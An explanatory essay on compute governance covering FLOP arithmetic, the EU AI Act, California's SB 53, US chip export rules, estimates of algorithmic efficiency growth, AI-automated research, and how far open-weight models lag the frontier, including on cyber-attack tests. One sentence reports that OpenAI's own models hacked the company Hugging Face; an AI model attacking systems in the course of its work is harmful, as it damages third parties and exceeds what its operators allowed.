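# Crucial considerations for compute governance: the strategic questions that can change which policies make sense

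## What compute policies are and what they are meant to do

"Compute" means the computing power behind AI systems and the chips that supply it. Compute governance uses access to compute to steer how people develop and use AI. Governments do this when they license chip exports, impose legal duties on very large AI projects, or pay for computers that universities can share. People who want the same things from AI often disagree about compute policy because they expect different effects from the same rule.

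### Operations, training and inference

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step on a chip, such as a multiplication. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the compute used in a training run in total FLOP. The Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 (one quadrillion) operations per second at the precision usual in training.

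Training produces a model, which is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, the model receives text in small pieces called tokens and predicts what comes next, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. As a rule of thumb, this takes six operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take a cluster of 20,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed about 52 days.

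Inference means running the finished model. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens from the same model takes 8 × 10^14 FLOP, less than an H100 can perform in one second at peak. About 45 billion such answers would use as much compute as the training did. Popular services reach totals of that order, and inference took most AI compute even before the current generation of systems. So training a leading model requires a large cluster of the kind few organizations control, while a single copy of the model may run on a few dozen chips.

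### Why chips are easier to govern than code

Nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes make the case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). They first argue that compute is important at the frontier, meaning the most capable current systems and the developers who build them. The compute used to train notable models had doubled roughly every six months since 2010. Chips' performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers spending more and building bigger clusters. The researchers also argue that compute is practical to govern because it has four properties that data, algorithms and talent lack or have to a lesser degree.

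Large clusters are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking, and its site needs permits, a grid connection and floor space of up to several football fields. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres were in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. Satellite images can reveal the buildings but show little about what the computers inside are doing. A determined state might also build a cluster underground.

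Chips are also excludable. Two users cannot use the same chip at the same moment, and whoever holds it can deny others access. No one can control access to a published algorithm this way. The US government tried to do so with the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Officials can also measure compute by counting chips and looking up the speed, memory and bandwidth of each type. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much talent a company employs.

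Finally, very few firms make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their circuits. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, such as the H100, in 2023. If production spreads to more firms and countries, this part of the case weakens.

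Sastry and colleagues doubt that regulating only harmful use, as governments do with most products, would contain the gravest risks from AI. Anyone who steals a model's weights, or downloads published ones, can run a copy where no regulator will find it. Serious harm also doesn't require heavy use, since a single session could yield the design of a new pathogen. Training needs a large cluster and happens before copies exist, so a government can intervene at that stage.

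This is a good argument that large clusters can be governed, but a weaker one that the danger comes from them. Sastry and colleagues treat training compute as a rough proxy for capability, and they concede that some specialised systems could be dangerous with little compute.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues sort compute policies by the capacity each gives a government. The first is visibility, the ability to know who is developing what. For example, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required US companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and to share the results of their safety tests. Before the order, officials had typically learned of a new frontier model from its public announcement. President Trump revoked the order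 in January 2025.

Allocation changes who has compute. As a small example, California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, includes a plan for a public computing cluster (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Export controls are also a form of allocation, but they take compute away.

Enforcement means making people follow a rule they would rather break. Chips themselves could enforce a compute cap, which limits the operations or hardware that a developer may use. Frontier training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so a manufacturer could build chips that communicate at full speed within a pre-authorised group and only slowly with chips outside it. The owner of many such groups could still run plenty of small jobs but could not efficiently join the groups for one very large job. Sastry and colleagues call mechanisms of this kind highly speculative.

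### The main rules in December 2026

Three sets of rules now tie legal consequences to quantities of compute.

- The EU AI Act. Under Article 51, as the EU adopted it in 2024, a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute counts by default as one with systemic risk. Its provider must address dangers such as biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now request documents, run evaluations and demand corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the changes that Help Net Security reports concern high-risk systems and banned uses, not the compute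 threshold. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, expects full effect in 2028.

- California's SB 53. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025. It applies to models above 10^26 operations, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of training a model further after its first run. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage risk, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. The law still stands. Federal attempts to override state AI laws had not produced a statute by 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), though a bill that could restrict such laws, the FRONTIER Act, is pending.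 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported.

- US chip export controls. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies with headquarters in China or certain other states wherever those companies operate. Since 19 November 2026 they also need one for chips bound for any data centre that gives such companies remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that also reflects numerical precision. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) sets out both requirements. The threshold equals roughly 750 H100s, by a TechCrunch estimate that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*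 (2026) relays. The new rule is an interim one, binding while the Commerce Department collects comments.

The European and Californian thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train one model, while the American export rule's threshold is based on the speed of hardware, so comparing them requires assuming a period of time. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The export rule therefore applies to customers far too small to train a model that SB 53 would cover. It is also the only one of the three that restricts how much compute anyone can get. The other two let developers train models of any size if they meet the resulting duties.

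### What makes a consideration crucial

A crucial consideration is a fact or argument such that anyone who accepts it has to reverse or greatly change their plan. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the idea in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk he gave at Oxford in July 2014, with a hiker who fine-tunes a compass bearing and works out how much water to pour away. If the compass turns out to be broken, all that fine-tuning is worthless. Bostrom also said that a crucial consideration "radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal", where expected value is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.

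Whether a government should impose export controls can depend on how a rival would respond. A government that wants to hold back a rival's AI may be able to block the chips the rival depends on. But blocking them gives the rival more reason to build its own chip industry, and once that industry exists, the government has lost its hold over supply, perhaps just before it needs it most. Suppose, using invented numbers, that blocking the chips today is worth 10, the later hold over supply is worth 30, and p is the probability that the block itself causes the rival to become self-sufficient. The expected value of blocking is then 10 − 30p, so the government should block the chips if p is below one third and keep selling them if p is above it.

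Sastry and colleagues report the worry that the United States restricted chips too early and should have kept China reliant on supply chains that democracies dominate, as well as the reply that China was pursuing independence long before the controls of October 2022. If the reply is right, p is small, because China would have made most of its effort toward independence anyway.

### Four goals that can conflict

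The same consideration can also favor a policy under one goal and count against it under another. Some advocates of compute policy want to slow frontier AI development so that safety research and public institutions have time to catch up. Others want one country or alliance to keep its lead over rivals. A third goal is oversight, regardless of the pace or who leads, and a fourth is wider access for universities, smaller firms and poorer countries.

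Reporting rules support oversight, but a regulator's collected details of every frontier training run would attract spies, and a leak could help rivals catch up with the leading country. An annual quota on chip production might slow frontier AI development, but it would probably raise prices and hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute. A government might prefer that chips go only to states that can police their use. Sastry and colleagues observe that such states tend to be richer, so this policy would deepen existing inequality. Advances in algorithmic efficiency, the capability that developers get from a given amount of compute, make a fixed compute threshold less effective, but they also put useful systems within reach of people with few chips.

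### From a rule to its outcome

Whatever its goal, a compute policy works through a chain of causes. The rule must first change who has compute or how much of it they can use. A cap of 10^26 FLOP on any training run changes this only if developers comply or a regulator can catch those who do not. The change in compute must then change capability, and it will do little if developers can compensate with better algorithms or by spending more operations on inference. Finally, the change in capability must affect what happens in the world. These effects are mixed, because a cap that delays a dangerous system may also delay a useful medicine.

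Other actors respond in the meantime. Developers under a cap may stockpile chips to use when it ends, and foreign rivals may continue development or find other suppliers. Each response changes who has compute, which starts the chain again. Some links in the chain take much longer than others. Sales to a rival can fall within weeks of a new export rule, while a new chip factory takes years to build, so a government can learn little from early shipment figures about whether its policy's effects will last.

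## Does limiting compute limit what AI can do?

Developers need less compute each year to get the same results, so AI can keep improving under a limit on compute. How much a limit holds AI back depends on how fast methods improve while it lasts, and on whether the limit also slows that improvement.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If training an equally capable model takes a third of the operations it took a year ago, a run of 10^25 FLOP today counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP of last year's compute. Hernandez and Brown made an early calculation in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency had risen 25-fold, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold.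 They measured the efficiency gain on image recognition and were unsure how well it represented the rest of AI.

Suppose that frontier training compute grows 5x a year, close to its pace since 2010, and that efficiency grows 3x. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 15x a year. If governments freeze physical compute at today's level and efficiency keeps its pace, effective compute still grows 3x a year. Capability has tended to rise by about the same amount each time compute multiplies by the same factor, so logarithms give a fairer comparison of the two growth rates. On a logarithmic scale, the freeze leaves ln 3 ÷ ln 15, or about 41%, of the growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, for every 2.7-fold increase in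 training compute. On that slope, capability rises about 7 points a year with the freeze and nearly 18 without it.

Other assumptions about efficiency change the result a great deal:

| Efficiency growth per year before the freeze | Efficiency growth after it | Growth of effective compute, before and after | Share of growth left (in logarithms) | Time to make what was a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
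| 3x | 3x | 15x, then 3x | 41% | 2.5 years |
| 6x | 6x | 30x, then 6x | 53% | 1.9 years |
| 3x | 1.5x | 15x, then 1.5x | 15% | 6.7 years |

In the last row the freeze also cuts efficiency growth, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

### Estimates of efficiency growth

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate it as the part of the rise in capability that the rise in training compute does not explain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) applies this method to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute required for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, according to a summary by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. Efficiency therefore rose a little under 3x a year, or about 22,000x over the whole period.

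Several other estimates are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists it alongside Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year and another group's figure of about 3x, derived from the prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware.

Two analyses from December 2025 gave much higher estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, puts models on a common capability scale and looks for later models that match earlier ones with less training compute. The yearly reductions in compute ranged from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. The paper calls this method quite unreliable. It has few data points, and short gaps between releases can produce absurd rates. For example, if one model matches another a month later with a fifth of the compute, the annual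 gain is 5^12, or about 240 million. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Californian AI safety institute MIRI, draws a line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and estimates a yearly reduction of 16x to 60x.

Part of the disagreement is over what to count. The 2024 estimate covers pre-training, the long first run on general text. MIRI includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Many recent models use more inference compute per answer, so some of the compute they appear to save in training is instead used at inference. Developers may also have tuned later models to the benchmarks.

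MIRI's figure also describes catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Developers who follow a leader know the goal is reachable, and can study the leader's published methods and train on its model's answers. Using 16x to 60x in the arithmetic above would leave 63% to 72% of growth after a freeze. But developers at a frozen frontier would have nobody ahead to copy, so the figure is better evidence about diffusion than about growth after a freeze.

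Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that early models can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, which makes the gain from better algorithms look small. They might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard target, in which case better algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the improvement. Even a careful estimate is very uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes post-training and estimates algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9x to 37x.

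Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Beren Millidge argues for this view in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly (as far as he can tell) from large AI laboratories. If he is right, developers could still get much of their improvement by buying data after a freeze. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pre-training text gives a one-time boost, but that developers can probably keep expanding the supply of post-training data and automate some of the work.

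### Gains that appear only at large scale

These estimates treat efficiency as a single multiplier that is the same for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested that assumption by trying to reconstruct the 22,000x from experiments. The researchers took a small modern language model, swapped its components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most single components made a difference of less than 2x. All the changes together gave 7.9x, less than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the individual gains. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76x, still 290 times smaller than the 22,000x.

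They then compared LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) process text one token after another and were standard before 2017. Transformers process all tokens at once and underlie today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they estimate that switching to Transformers gave a 352x efficiency gain. That switch and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text account for 88% of the progress they can reconstruct, measured in logarithms. Their total gain is 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms yielded only perhaps 20x, less than Moore's law gives in the same time.

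Under a freeze, a method of this kind keeps its advantage at the frozen scale but stops gaining. Developers stuck at the scale where Transformers gave a 29x advantage would have kept that advantage but never reached 352x. Cunningham and colleagues put efficiency growth at small scale at about 1.5x a year, the figure in the last row of the table. This is the closest evidence available, although a frontier frozen at today's scale differs from a laboratory that was always small.

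The reconstruction has weaknesses. Its largest models had 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 lie about six orders of magnitude above the smallest runs in the fit, so a small error in the slope would change the multiplier a lot. The analysis also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

Ho and colleagues considered whether better methods change the slope itself, but they found an effect close to zero in their historical data and left it out of their main model. The experiments deserve more weight on this point, because compute and methods improved together over the decade and a statistical fit can hardly separate their effects. Cunningham and colleagues go further and consider the single-multiplier formula refuted.

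Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found a similar pattern but drew a different lesson for policy. They trained small models at two sizes. The improvements they had classed as independent of compute gave a combined gain of up to 3.5x. Those they had classed as dependent on compute caused a net loss at the smaller size and had almost no net effect at the larger. They conclude that restrictions on hardware may slow progress but cannot prevent it. Gundlach and colleagues stress instead that limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially. Both can be true, since the first group asks whether any progress would remain under a limit and the second asks how much.

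### How much compute it takes to find a better method

A compute limit could also slow the discovery of new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined this by estimating the compute used in the research behind methods that developers have adopted. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail, and in the earlier models from which they descend. For each innovation, he estimated the total operations used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips used.

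The experiments in the Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips from 2016. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them all in about 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP. Many of these nine are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers can check the result without training a model, though testing can take a lot of hardware. Barnett lists ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, as using negligible FLOP but hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

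Innovations are requiring more compute. Among those that used a meaningful number of operations, the total number of operations grew 2.53x a year (95% interval 1.86x to 3.38x), and hardware speed grew 2.14x a year. Both grew faster than chips' performance per dollar, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fitted under various compute caps. A hardware cap of eight H100s would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival states. But if the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that use a meaningful number of operations will need 10^24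 FLOP. Caps at that level might then start to limit innovation, although they would be only a tenth to a hundredth of what frontier developers used for training in 2025.

The main weakness of Barnett's totals is that they come from published papers, which report the experiments that worked. The totals leave out failed attempts and early exploration, and often later work to confirm that a method holds up at scale, so the laboratories used more compute than he counts. The laboratories might also have managed with less, because researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. Barnett covers only pre-training and only open models, which excludes anything OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not made public.

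A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if the price of compute had stayed constant, most of the clever ideas would never have appeared, because researchers could not have afforded the trial and error that published accounts leave out. Another commenter agrees that more expensive compute might have prevented some experiments, but expects that hardware restrictions will not be enough in the long run.

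Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer, so the count could overstate or understate how much a cap limits progress. The most valuable change in the catalogue was among those that needed the least compute to test, and it would have been allowed under any of these caps. But its value grew with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers who cannot run large experiments may fail to recognise such a method. Some methods may look worse than the old ones until someone tries them at a scale that a cap forbids.

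### Substitutes and complements

If researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder, a cap slows them only a little. Economists express this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the labour of researchers, both set to 1 before the cap. With equal weights, research output is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

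The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

If a cap cuts K to a tenth, output falls to 43% of its old level when σ is 2 and to 18% when σ is ½. If the developer then multiplies its research labour by ten, output rises to three times its pre-cap level when σ is 2, but only to just under 20% of that level when σ is ½. In the second case, adding even more researchers could never raise output above 20%.

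Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, which is how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. A company that can easily swap one for the other should have moved strongly towards compute, so σ can be estimated from the size of the shift. Their first estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers clear substitutes.

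They then changed the definition of the input, because what matters may be the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its latest model. This number is the company's research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. As frontier runs grew, such experiments became more expensive even though chips became cheaper. With this definition, the estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

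The data can't show which version of the model is right. There are 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs took 10% of R&D compute and experiments took the other 90%. The fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the second version of the model, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

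*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same open question of whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. In Barnett's trend, the compute behind published innovations grew about 2.5x a year, while frontier training compute grew 4x to 5x. If published papers are a fair guide to what happens inside companies, this suggests that useful experiments do need more compute over time, but less than proportionally, which would put the truth between the two estimates.

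### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker make dated forecasts of AI capabilities based on the view that compute is the bottleneck. They use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organization METR of how long a task, in human working time, AI agents can complete with a given reliability. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

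In the first of their model's two equations, the time horizon depends on effective training compute. In the second, algorithmic efficiency improves at a rate that depends on experimental compute, and new ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises. Neither equation includes researchers' labour. Because the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates in the past, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. If compute were frozen completely, efficiency would keep rising, but at a rate that shrinks towards zero, which is a harsher outcome than the one in the last row of the table.

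Whitfill and colleagues tested one of the model's predictions on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with the same methods at several sizes. The model predicts that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after a correction for how well the developers had balanced model size and data. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, and with only two families, the researchers do not treat the result as decisive.

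The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information. In these projections, growth continues at about its past pace until 2028 and then slows. Agents are then forecast to reach a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slowdown. The trend is based on models up to 2025, so the delays are more informative than the dates themselves.

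The forecasts still show delays under some changes to the assumptions. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. When they allowed for the flattening, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years in the main model to seven. Neither check covers the most important possibility, which is that AI systems do the research and progress speeds up without more compute. The model excludes this case by construction.

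### When AI does the research

If AI systems take over research, the intellectual work will also require compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates three uses of compute: training models, running experiments, and running the AI systems that do the intellectual work. The third use is growing quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

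Those economists ask when AI progress would accelerate on its own, with human labour and compute held fixed. More capable AI adds to research effort, which improves efficiency, which raises capability further. Progress accelerates if the strengths of these three effects multiply to more than 1. From existing data, they set the return on research effort at about 1 and the effect of efficiency on capability at about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the slope used earlier. Progress would therefore accelerate if each extra point on the index raised research effort by more than about 15%.

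Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9% or less. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast with AI help. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their speedup. They expect the gain per point to rise as systems improve, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

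A shortage of compute could stop the loop at several places. AI researchers might run out of compute for experiments, or of chips to run on. They may also exhaust the easy discoveries. When METR paid for agents to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found savings cheaply at first, but their results levelled off once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. Better algorithms might also need bigger training runs before they improve capability. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone doesn't change that, but doubling both raises it to 40,000.

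They also give a reason why the past may be a poor guide. Developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up and looking for such methods. Under a long freeze, both people and AI systems would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories do today. The slowdown that Gundlach and colleagues expect could then be temporary.

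### Which policies gain and which lose

Suppose that a dangerous capability requires 1,000 times the effective compute of today's frontier and that, without a limit on compute, the defences against it will be ready three years after it arrives. If efficiency grows 3x a year, a freeze on compute delays the capability by about 3.7 years, long enough for the defences to be ready first. If efficiency grows 6x a year, the delay is only 1.8 years, which is too short. If the freeze also slows efficiency growth from 3x to 1.5x a year, the delay exceeds 14 years, and a much looser limit would be enough.

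If better methods depend on large amounts of compute, the case for broad limits on hardware strengthens the most. A quota on chip production or a cap on a developer's total compute limits what is available for training, experiments and running AI researchers. A cap on the size of a single training run is weaker and could backfire. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, progress in finding better methods depends on the number of experiments near frontier size. If a cap holds training runs at 10^26 FLOP while a developer keeps buying chips, the developer can run more of those experiments every year, which speeds up its search for more efficient methods.

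If most gains need little compute, limits on its quantity lose much of their value, and so do fixed thresholds, which cover less as efficiency rises. Sanderson and colleagues recommend that regulators learn to anticipate algorithmic research and perhaps guide it, and Barnett wants legal frameworks alongside compute caps. Duties based on what a model can do in tests would stay effective longer than duties based on its training FLOP. Securing unpublished methods would also matter more, since a stolen method works on anyone's chips. If Millidge is right about data, regulators would need to watch what developers buy from companies like Surge AI as well as what they train.

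If AI systems come to do most of the research, it becomes important to govern the compute that runs them. Reports on individual training runs would reveal little about that compute, but a limit on total hardware would still restrict it. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish, including how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside their laboratories and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and inference. A reporting rule that covered these figures would be useful whichever answer is right, because regulators could see whether efficiency growth was speeding up or slowing down before deciding how tight a limit to set.

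## How long a fixed compute limit keeps its effect

A compute limit set in FLOP stays fixed while the capability it is meant to restrict becomes easier to reach. Whether the limit is still effective a few years later depends on who can reach that capability by then, how far ahead the strongest developers are, and whether anyone has used the time to prepare.

### The access effect and the performance effect

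When training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford a given capability, and every developer gets more capability from a given budget. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. It takes the distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied it to the amount of data a model needs.

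Suppose that a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and that three developers can use 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP. The largest developer can train it now. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the middle one can train it in about 2.1 years and the smallest in about 4.2. After 2.1 years, the largest developer can do with 10^26 FLOP what would have taken 10^27 at the start, so it is the first to find any new capabilities at that level.

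For simplicity, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same methods, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap. Publishing a model's weights immediately closes the gap for everyone who downloads them.

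The lead matters less where extra performance stops being useful. Classifiers passed 99% accuracy on a standard set of handwritten digits in the early 2000s, so a developer with a hundred times the compute had little left to gain there. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Leaders who reach it stop improving, and smaller developers slowly catch up. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expects a similar pattern for AI models in general, with "meek" models trained on modest resources approaching the best ones, because each extra dollar of training compute brings less improvement than the last. If so, a limit based on the size of training runs would distinguish between models that perform almost equally well.

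But even a small lead can be valuable in direct competition. A trading firm profits from being slightly faster than its rivals, and a lawyer can win with a slightly better argument. If AI defence against AI attack works the same way, the strongest developers would remain useful as defenders long after their lead had become hard to notice in ordinary use.

### When a capability slips under the limit

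Let a capability need C FLOP today, and let algorithmic efficiency grow by a factor of g each year. After t years the capability needs C/g^t, so it drops below a limit L when

t = ln(C/L) / ln g.

For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today:

| Efficiency growth per year | Time until it needs under 10^25 FLOP | Time until it needs under 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
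| 16x | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

Cheaper chips add to the access effect. The operations needed to reach a given capability fall tenfold in 2.1 years. If performance per dollar also keeps doubling about every two years, the cost of reaching that capability falls about twentyfold over the same period. Because a limit in FLOP doesn't adjust for price, more developers can afford a run just under it every year.

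The right row depends on whom the limit binds. The 16x figure is the low end of MIRI's estimate for catching up with a leader, so it fits a national rule or any other limit that some developers are free to exceed. If a worldwide cap held, the slower rows would fit better, so that cap should keep its effect longer than a limit that binds only some developers.

In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 came within the margin of error of GPT-5's capability score less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the training compute. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2 and took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between the two estimates. One pair of models cannot establish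 how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls, and Epoch AI marks its compute estimate for GPT-5 as speculative. Some of the apparent reduction in training compute could also come from using more compute per answer.

A fixed threshold covers more models as the largest training runs grow. If those runs keep growing 5x a year, they will reach about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2.1 years. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would by then cover models well behind the frontier, but it would miss a model trained on 10^25 FLOP with the capabilities that worried legislators when they set the threshold.

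### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shows how quickly capabilities reach people who could not train a model themselves. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026. Its October 2025 analysis had put the lag at three months.

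The gap in cyber capabilities seems to be somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports tests of two leading open models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. An attack on that network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI estimates the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so these tests show what a model can do against a weak target.

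A later measurement gives a similar figure. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, though its summary doesn't give a lag in months.

Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that uses 17 benchmarks, counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score. The lag is four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The lags probably differ because developers of open models train on tasks close to the public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training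 data. But the private figure could be too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one private benchmark, which may have raised the closed models' scores.

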